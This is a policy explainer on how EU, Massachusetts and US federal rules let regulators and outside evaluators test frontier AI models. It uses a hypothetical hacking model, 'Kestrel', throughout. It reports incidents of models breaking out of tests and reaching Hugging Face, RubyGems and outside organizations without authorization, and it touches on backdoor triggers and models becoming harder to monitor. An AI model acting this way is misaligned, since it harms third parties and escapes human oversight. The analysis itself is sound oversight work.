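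The developer doesn't choose the expert, but it can object in writing that the expert lacks the required independence or skill. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves this "manifestly and unequivocally". The bar is high, presumably to stop developers from delaying an evaluation by objecting to every expert. The clause on dismissal cites the wrong paragraph for these objections.

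The Commission normally finds experts through an open call. It can use such a call to set up a standing list and then pick from it without another selection procedure, which would save weeks in an urgent case. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or select experts through a procedure in the EU's general financial rules.

A panel member who voted to issue an alert about Kestrel could therefore end up testing Kestrel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, requires the European Commission to check whether an evaluation would compromise the member's other work for the panel. The panel's rules don't require a check on whether having voted for an alert might bias the evaluation. The Commission could avoid the problem by choosing someone who had voted against the alert or had not taken part.

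### Keeping a model off the market

A full evaluation may be too slow if a model is already causing harm. Article 5 of the European Commission's 2026 regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including an order that keeps a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings and without first evaluating the model.

The Commission must meet two conditions. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act.

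Under the second condition, the Commission can't ban a model merely because it is dangerous. In practice, this may not constrain the Commission much. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so if criminals were using Kestrel to shut down hospitals, the Commission could argue that the developer had broken the Act because its safeguards were plainly inadequate. The condition would protect a developer better if the only evidence of danger were a worrying test score and the developer had followed the Code carefully.

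The regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures. A developer whose main product was off the market for months could lose far more than it would pay in fines.

### From an alert to a fine

The scientific panel can start the process that leads to an evaluation. It has 60 members, the most its rules allow, who serve two-year terms. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must be citizens of the EU or of closely associated countries such as Norway.

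Some members might suspect that Kestrel is much better at breaking into hospital networks than its developer has reported, but lack the evidence to convince the others. A member acting as rapporteur for the task can then ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand information from the developer, provided a third of the panel (20 members) agrees. The Office has two weeks to answer and can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

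A simple majority of all members, at least 31, must vote to issue the alert. This protects developers from false alarms, but it is a lot to ask of experts who have other jobs. The Commission pays panel members for tasks the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently aren't paid for it.

The Office must deal with a complete alert within two weeks. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the two weeks start only when that evidence arrives. It can close the alert without acting. Suppose it decides to evaluate Kestrel instead. It informs and consults the Board, and the panel's secretariat assigns three members to advise on the case. The Office skips the dialogue, and the Commission gives the developer ten working days to provide enough capacity for a long series of tests and a version of Kestrel without safeguards.

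Experts from the standing list run the hospital scenario 200 times, and Kestrel takes over the network in 90 attempts, or 45 percent, compared with the 20 percent the developer had reported. The Commission can use Article 93 to require the developer to reduce the risk and, if necessary, to restrict Kestrel's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

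Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for breaking its duties, for example by running evaluations that fall short of the state of the art, or for refusing access to the model. A test result alone doesn't justify a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, notes that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, so staying silent doesn't avoid a fine.

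To impose a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to send a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The March 2026 draft allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's full evidence, but not its internal documents, if they agree to keep it confidential.

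If Kestrel's developer had a worldwide annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be 3 percent of that, or €60 million. With a turnover of €300 million, 3 percent would be €9 million, so the higher limit of €15 million would apply. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation, including a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total can't normally exceed ten.

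The rules set no deadline for completing an evaluation or reaching a final decision. In this example, the alert takes two weeks, access takes another two, and the tests take four, the period described in the Code as appropriate for most risks. The developer then has three weeks to reply. That makes eleven weeks, not counting any time for the Commission to choose experts, analyse the results or write its findings. Kestrel could stay on sale throughout unless the Commission ordered interim measures.

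### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 developers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

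Some of the requests concerned copyright and transparency, especially those sent to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Others concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how developers protect their models against security threats, allow independent external testing, and monitor them after release. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

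The question about external testing gives developers a reason to involve outside testers, even if they haven't signed the Code. Developers can lawfully answer that they use none, but the Office will probably ask why their own tests were enough.

The Office also opened three channels for other people to report violations. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains how they differ in who can use them and for what.

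| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General complaints tool | Any person or organization | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not developers' duties for general-purpose models | No |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Developers' duties for general-purpose models | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer | Any violation or harmful practice | Yes |

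A hospital that suspected Kestrel's developer of skipping its safety tests couldn't use the general tool, because safety testing is among the duties the tool doesn't cover. A software company that had built a product on Kestrel could complain under the rules in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But it would have to give its name, and Kestrel's developer could see the file when defending itself, so few companies will want to accuse a supplier they depend on.

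The whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three for safety. An engineer who knew that managers had hidden a bad test result could report it anonymously, and stay anonymous while answering the Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An outside evaluator working for the developer might also qualify.

The Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, with model testing and evaluation among his responsibilities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The scientific panel had held its first meeting by the beginning of August. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

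In the autumn the Commission looked into incidents in which models had broken out of tests. OpenAI's models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that both had voluntarily disclosed some documents, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

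By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That makes a secret evaluation of either company's models unlikely. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

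Formal proceedings could lead to a fine without the Commission testing a model. But if the Commission finds the companies' replies insufficient, it will also have met the condition for an evaluation on the first ground. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the Future Society and other organizations urge the EU to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines. They argue that the most demanding duties currently depend on what developers declare about themselves.

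### Learning of an attack from a blog post

The strongest criticism of the Commission came from Brando Benifei, who complained that the EU learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, said that "Europe's response to it has been silence".

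In July the Commission could not yet force OpenAI to answer questions. But since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk had had to report serious incidents. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

The Commission responded more forcefully in September. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers "to get their house in order" and that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He added that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. According to another statement that month, everything needed to enforce security safeguards was already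 in place.

These replies show that the Commission has strong powers once it knows about a problem, but they don't address Benifei's complaint about how it finds out. The Office still depends heavily on developers' reports, and a developer that hides an incident may escape notice unless the victim goes public. The whistleblower tool could help, but only if employees know about it and trust it.

### Can the Commission reach a model that is still in testing?

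The incidents have also exposed a legal dispute over how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Act exempts research, development and testing before a model goes on the market, and the attacks happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on the question. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market.

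The Commission maintains that developers must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that officials argue the exemption stops applying once an escaped model affects people outside the laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

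Recital 114, under which developers should evaluate a model before its first release, gives the Commission some support. But it doesn't prove that officials may test an unreleased model, because the Commission could check after the release whether the developer had evaluated it. The argument about effects fits the purpose of the exemption better. Lawmakers wanted to protect research, and breaking into another company's servers is hard to describe as research, even if the model did it during a test.

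The dispute matters less if a model was already available in the EU when it escaped, because the exemption would then be much harder to claim. Faisal reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, some of its powers won't help with an unreleased model. It can't recall a model that hasn't been released, and keeping a model off the market doesn't stop its developer from using it internally. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer could also say it had shut down the model and was now using a different one. Pandit suggested that regulators could require other measures, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer had fixed the safety problems.

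### A small team with strong powers

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. At about the same time, a Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 staff and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The AI safety team is probably the same unit that Stan describes. The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams.

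A thorough evaluation would take up a large part of this unit. Suppose the Office tested Kestrel for all four risks that the Code requires every developer to consider, with three specialists working on each for a month. That would occupy 12 people, a third of the unit. Three such evaluations at once would leave nobody to read model reports, assess developers' replies or follow up on incidents. The Office could probably manage several full evaluations a year, but it couldn't test every new version of every frontier model.

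Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French organization that works on AI risk, wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Office can also limit a test to a single risk, or appoint outside experts with skills it lacks. Those experts would only partly solve this problem, because the Office's own staff would still have to choose them, define the tests and judge the results. The best-qualified experts may also have recent contracts with developers.

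The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, which would increase its staff by about a quarter. The increase depends on the EU's budget for 2027.

Political pressure may be as serious a constraint as staffing. Most of the leading developers are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Benifei wants the Commission to give the Office political backing as well as money and expertise. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to influence how the rules are enforced for years, and the sixth month ends on 2 February 2027.

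## June to December 2026: Congress and Massachusetts consider stronger requirements

Illinois will have auditors check whether a company keeps its own promises. The Massachusetts Senate and some members of Congress want outsiders to judge how dangerous the company's models are, regardless of what it has promised. Neither proposal is law yet. The main bill in Congress will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it hasn't passed, and the Massachusetts bill will lapse if the two chambers don't agree on it by 5 January.

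### An evaluation every 120 days

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed S.3228, an economic development bill. Section 164 would require large frontier developers to have outsiders assess the catastrophic risks of their models at least once every 120 days. No US state has required this before, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The harm thresholds are about the same as in the other state laws: at least 50 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The state's attorney general could sue developers that break the rules.

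The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Michael Rush offered the day before the bill passed, sets out how the evaluations would work. Each developer would first publish its own risk report, covering the models it sells and any internal model that is materially more capable than those. The report would have to give enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. The developer would update the report at least every 180 days.

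An outside evaluator would then:

- assess each type of catastrophic risk, considering what the models can do, how they could cause harm and how good the safeguards are
- assess how far the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes the risks greater or harder to monitor
- review the developer's risk report, including its methods and redactions, and explain any disagreement with it

The developer could divide this work among several evaluators, for instance one for biology and another for hacking. If each of the three yearly rounds took the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate, evaluations would take up about a quarter of the working year. The developer would also undergo a separate annual compliance audit, very similar to the one in Illinois.

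The evaluator would get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including access to the developer's most capable models. The developer would also have to give reasonable answers to the evaluator's questions. The amendment doesn't mention versions of a model without safeguards, so an evaluator who wanted one would have to argue that it was reasonably necessary. The developer could restrict copying and note-taking, as in Illinois.

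The amendment uses the same independence test as the EU's Code, under which the evaluator may have "no financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer. The developer would still choose the evaluator and normally pay it, at market rates that couldn't depend on the findings. But before starting, the evaluator would have to certify its independence to the attorney general and disclose its funding and any other recent work for the developer, including consulting.

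The evaluator would also publish its own report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the auditor's report.

The attorney general would write standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system and look for public or pooled funding, which could make evaluators less dependent on developers' money. The office could also publish ratings of evaluators. The attorney general would have a year to produce this plan, but the evaluations are due to start on 1 January 2027, so the first few rounds could take place without official standards. If the negotiators need until 5 January to agree, the start date will have passed.

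### A warning without a consequence

Kestrel, the imagined model from earlier sections, took over a simulated hospital network in 12 of 20 attempts. Its developer had promised extra safeguards only if it succeeded more than 18 times, so an Illinois auditor would find that the developer had kept its promise. A Massachusetts evaluator could write that a model with this success rate and Kestrel's existing safeguards is a serious danger to hospitals, and that the developer was wrong to call the risk low in its risk report.

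The developer could then keep selling Kestrel. Ryan reports that the state couldn't use the findings to halt AI development, and the amendment doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. If a developer launched a new model the day after one evaluation ended, the next evaluation might come 120 days later and its public report 30 days after that. Customers could be using the model for five months before they could read an independent assessment of it. An evaluator might see some models earlier, because its access isn't limited to models on sale.

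The amendment also doesn't expressly require evaluators to run their own tests. An evaluator that mostly reviewed the developer's results could claim to have made an independent assessment, unless the attorney general's standards ruled this out.

Even so, a developer that ignored a published warning could lose sales or face lawsuits, because a hospital choosing between two models could read it, as could lawyers for the victims of an attack.

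### Anthropic and OpenAI disagree

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal and calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". It wants states to regulate more strictly until there is a federal standard. Google and OpenAI oppose the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), OpenAI wrote on 18 and 19 August to the negotiating committee and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, urging them to copy Illinois instead.

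OpenAI mainly warns that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the attacks legislators fear. The amendment's text gives this little direct support, since a developer could release such a model first and have it evaluated afterwards. Reviews could still delay releases indirectly, because engineers helping evaluators can't also prepare a launch, and a company might hold a model back to avoid a critical report in its first weeks on sale. Defenders would be worse off if they had to wait longer for a tool that finds flaws in their software. But a model that finds flaws for defenders can usually find them for attackers too, so it is among the models that most need an outside check.

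Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's work on state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison seems fair about the effort involved but misleading about the disruption, because evaluators can test one copy of a model while customers use another. A developer can also pass the Illinois audit and still have a dangerous model.

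Fowler also told Ryan that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." This is a weak objection to the Massachusetts bill alone, because the bill copies much of the Illinois audit and adds a second requirement that doesn't contradict it. The objection would be stronger if five states each demanded their own evaluation, with different intervals and definitions, because companies would then be paying a small number of qualified evaluators to repeat each other's work.

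Anthropic is right that the proposal is stronger than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but its usefulness would depend on the quality of the evaluations it produces. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Three reports a year based on poor tests could reassure people who ought to be worried. Anthropic may also have a commercial motive, though that wouldn't make the proposal a bad one. If the company already pays for much of the outside testing that the law would require, the law would mainly raise its competitors' costs.

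### A few weeks left in Massachusetts

The provision may fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The Senate attached it to a $575 million borrowing package, along with a controversial change to a voter-approved tax rebate law, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had passed its own version, without rules on frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July.

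Three senators and three representatives have been negotiating since 30 July, including Finegold, who supports the provision. The end of July would have been the deadline under the legislature's old rules, but new rules allow later votes on negotiated bills (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). The talks were still going on as of 3 December. Mendelsohn reports that the House budget chair, Aaron Michlewitz, said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then under negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. Both men are among the six negotiators.

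Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the provision. She left AI safeguards out of her own economic development proposal, and in September she called for federal regulation, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026). Moberg (2026) reports in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* that Finegold agrees regulation should be a federal priority but thinks states should step in with safeguards. Virginia has been more cautious, passing a law that only calls for a study.

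### The Great American AI Act

Several members of Congress want a single national rule, and most proposals would stop states from making their own. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself, so lasting preemption still depends on Congress.

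On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, imposed a federal requirement for outside audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The auditors would have been independent verification organizations, private bodies that need a government licence. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, adds that the draft would have written existing federal AI programs into law.

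House Democrats rejected the draft bill within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. One safety group complained that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill covered so many subjects that its opponents could object to different parts of it.

### Two examinations in the FRONTIER Act

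Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, a narrower bill drawn from the June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and create two kinds of outside examination.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
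|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Examiner | An auditor, who needs no licence | An organization with a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Question | Has the developer followed its safety framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
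| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| First one due | A year after the bill becomes law | A year after the department licenses an organization that can take on a client |

The largest companies would need both. If Kestrel's developer earned $2 billion a year, its three-year total of $6 billion would pass the higher revenue test. But if it had spent only $8 billion on AI in that time, it would need just the audit. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them, so it couldn't extend the requirements to a smaller company whose model turned out to be dangerous.

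The audit would closely follow the Illinois one but improve on it by giving the auditor access to the company's staff and systems as well as its documents.

Verification goes much further, because the organization would judge whether the company's safety framework is adequate. To get a licence, an organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The developer would then choose among the licensed organizations. The department could revoke an organization's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could not do so if the organization had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which gives organizations a reason to report problems with a client's model.

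Losing its licence is almost the only penalty a licensed organization would face. The bill protects these organizations from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without this protection, few firms might want the work, since one lawsuit could ruin them. But it weakens the financial incentive to judge risks correctly, which the Institute for Law and AI hoped to create with compulsory insurance.

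Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could improve the tests, but it could also make them more lenient if developers choose the least demanding verifiers. The department would have to detect that leniency.

The organizations would apply an odd standard, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Kestrel is worth $3 billion a year to its users, and one organization estimates a 1 percent chance each year that criminals will use it in an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so Kestrel passes. If a second organization puts the chance at 5 percent, the expected loss is $5 billion a year and Kestrel fails. Nobody has the data to show which estimate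 is right. The standard also allows benefits to Kestrel's customers to offset deaths among people who never used it.

### From a bad report to an emergency order

The verification organization would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. If it found that Kestrel's limit of 18 successful attacks in 20 was far too high and recommended a limit of two, the developer would have 14 days to say what it would do. The organization would then have seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. By day 30, the department would have the developer's formal response and the public would have a redacted report. Officials could read the full version on request, which they can't do in Illinois.

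The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for some failures, such as not hiring a verification organization. But the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to accept the organization's recommendations, so the developer could reply that it disagreed and intended to keep the limit at 18. The department could close this gap in its detailed rules, which must address corrective action.

If the organization concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use. The European Commission can also keep a model off the market, but no US official has a comparable power designed for frontier AI.

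The first order would be provisional and could last up to 45 days. The Secretary could issue it on a preliminary judgment, and without warning the developer if there was no time. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

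The bill gives these severe powers to the Secretary, a political appointee who could act too slowly against a company the president likes or too quickly against one the president dislikes. Time limits, written reasons and review by a federal court in Washington offer some protection against acting too quickly. The bill also bars other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model in any other way on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It offers much less protection against a Secretary who refuses to act, because the Secretary does not have to issue an order even after a verification organization has raised the alarm.

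Congress could instead require the Secretary to get a court's approval before suspending a model. This would protect a company against a hasty or political decision, but the days it takes could matter a great deal in an emergency.

"Imminent" may also be hard to prove. Kestrel's ability to break into hospitals is a danger on the day of its release, but an attack might come in a week, in two years or never. The bill defines the term as "present or impending", which doesn't settle how close the harm has to be.

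### The federal testing institute

The Commerce Department already has a body that tests frontier models. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on national security and American competitiveness. It remained the main federal contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models.

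The institute relies on agreements with developers because no statute requires a company to hand over a model. It also can't block a release if it finds something alarming. Companies may share more with officials who can't punish them, and government testers can draw on secret information about weapons and foreign hackers that private evaluators lack. But a company that fears a bad result can decline to take part.

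The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the institute. It would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the verification organizations and receive their reports. Before making the finding needed for a final emergency order, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant test methods the Secretary had published. The institute would be the obvious place to develop them. The bill gives federal officials no general right to test a model themselves. They could order a very large developer to get an extra assessment, for instance after a serious incident, but a private organization would carry it out.

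### What would happen to state laws

The June draft would have frozen state laws for three years, but the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date. It covers fewer subjects. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning:

- disclosure of catastrophic risks
- outside auditing and verification related to those risks
- reports of safety incidents

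They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

This would apply to the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and to the Massachusetts evaluations. The word "new" leaves some doubt, because Illinois could argue that its audit requirement isn't new if the governor signed it into law before Congress acted. A developer could answer that a ban on enforcing state laws makes little sense unless it covers existing ones. The developer's reading seems more natural, but a court might have to decide.

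The ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish the safety frameworks the bill requires. During that year, New York might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement, and no federal requirement would yet be in effect. The verification duty could begin much later, or never, because it depends on the department licensing a first organization, and the department has no deadline for doing so.

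Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the bill would replace a patchwork of state rules with clear and uniform standards. Uniformity is worth more under this bill than under a federal law based on disclosure alone, which Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued would be inadequate. States would give up audits of whether developers keep their promises in exchange for assessments of the risks themselves. But if the verification organizations proved too lenient, no state could try something stricter unless Congress changed the law.

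State attorneys general would keep a role. They could choose to receive developers' reports, and could sue companies that broke the federal rules.

### OpenAI backs parts of the federal bill

OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This partly fits its complaint in Massachusetts about conflicting state rules, but fits less well with its warning that frequent reviews could delay defensive cybersecurity models. The federal bill would also have outsiders assess the company's risks at least twice a year, and would let the government suspend a model. If frequent reviews would delay those models under Massachusetts law, they could do so under federal law too. OpenAI backed only parts of the bill, so it could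 still object to others.

### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. On 23 July the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both the House and Senate by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

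## 2025 to 2026: What outside evaluators were able to find out

Almost all outside evaluation of frontier models up to the end of 2026 was voluntary. Developers chose the evaluators, decided what to show them and usually had some control over what they could publish. Evaluators still found serious problems, but rarely had enough access or time to rule out others.

### How much access is enough

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but defines the word only loosely. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make the definition more precise. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another. They propose three levels of access and match each to a standard in the Code's definition.

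| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative than the state of the art |
| Access to the model | Requests and responses, with safeguards off and reasoning traces visible | Also further training, and the probabilities of possible next words | Also a full view of the model's internal signals, and the ability to change them |
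| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, details of its safeguards | Also the methods behind the developer's own tests | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

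They read the Code as requiring developers who follow it to offer at least Level 1. They think Level 2 is "clearly within reach", because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. They found no case of an outside evaluator trying Level 3 methods on a model whose weights the developer keeps private. The levels are based on public information about what companies had done by then, so they will need updating as practice changes.

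The main argument for deeper access is that evaluators with shallow access miss dangers. Suppose someone tampered with the training data of Kestrel, the imagined model from earlier sections, so that it attacks any network when it reads a secret phrase. An evaluator who sends ordinary requests will almost certainly never type the phrase. Charnock and colleagues point out that such a trigger is very hard to find from the outside, even with the full training data, and easier to find by examining the model's internals. Deeper access can also prevent false alarms by letting evaluators rerun a worrying test to see whether the result holds.

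The main argument against giving evaluators more access is security. Besides theft, Charnock and colleagues mention the risk that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, described two incidents in its own systems. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. The incidents are a good reason to keep unreleased models on the developer's servers during evaluation, but a weaker reason to limit what evaluators can see.

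### Who tested what in 2025

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared outside testing at eight developers for its AI Safety Index. Much of the information came from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | An early version of the model | Not given |
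| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, UK AISI and Microsoft | A version without safeguards | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Safety filters switched off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | A version without safeguards | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A research academy under China's industry ministry | A version without safeguards | Not given |
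| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – |

Charnock and colleagues estimated that outside evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less. They also concluded that no developer appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, which conflicts with xAI's answer. xAI did not name its evaluators, so nobody could check its answer with them.

The testers of GPT-5 covered biology, hacking, deception and the automation of AI research. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the comparison lists only tests for misalignment, the pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. Microsoft, one of GPT-5's nine testers, was a major investor in OpenAI and would have trouble meeting the Code's standard of independence.

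OpenAI finished outside tests of GPT-5 after many of its staff had begun using the model, which the Code allows. xAI and Z.ai reported finishing outside tests of their own models before wide internal use.

Developers also had a lot of influence over what the public learned. Outside evaluators who tested GPT-5 before release needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into the technical document that accompanied the model. Google DeepMind's own experts rated the severity of outside evaluators' findings and wrote the reports.

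In 2026 some evaluators moved from testing finished models to examining how companies use AI internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

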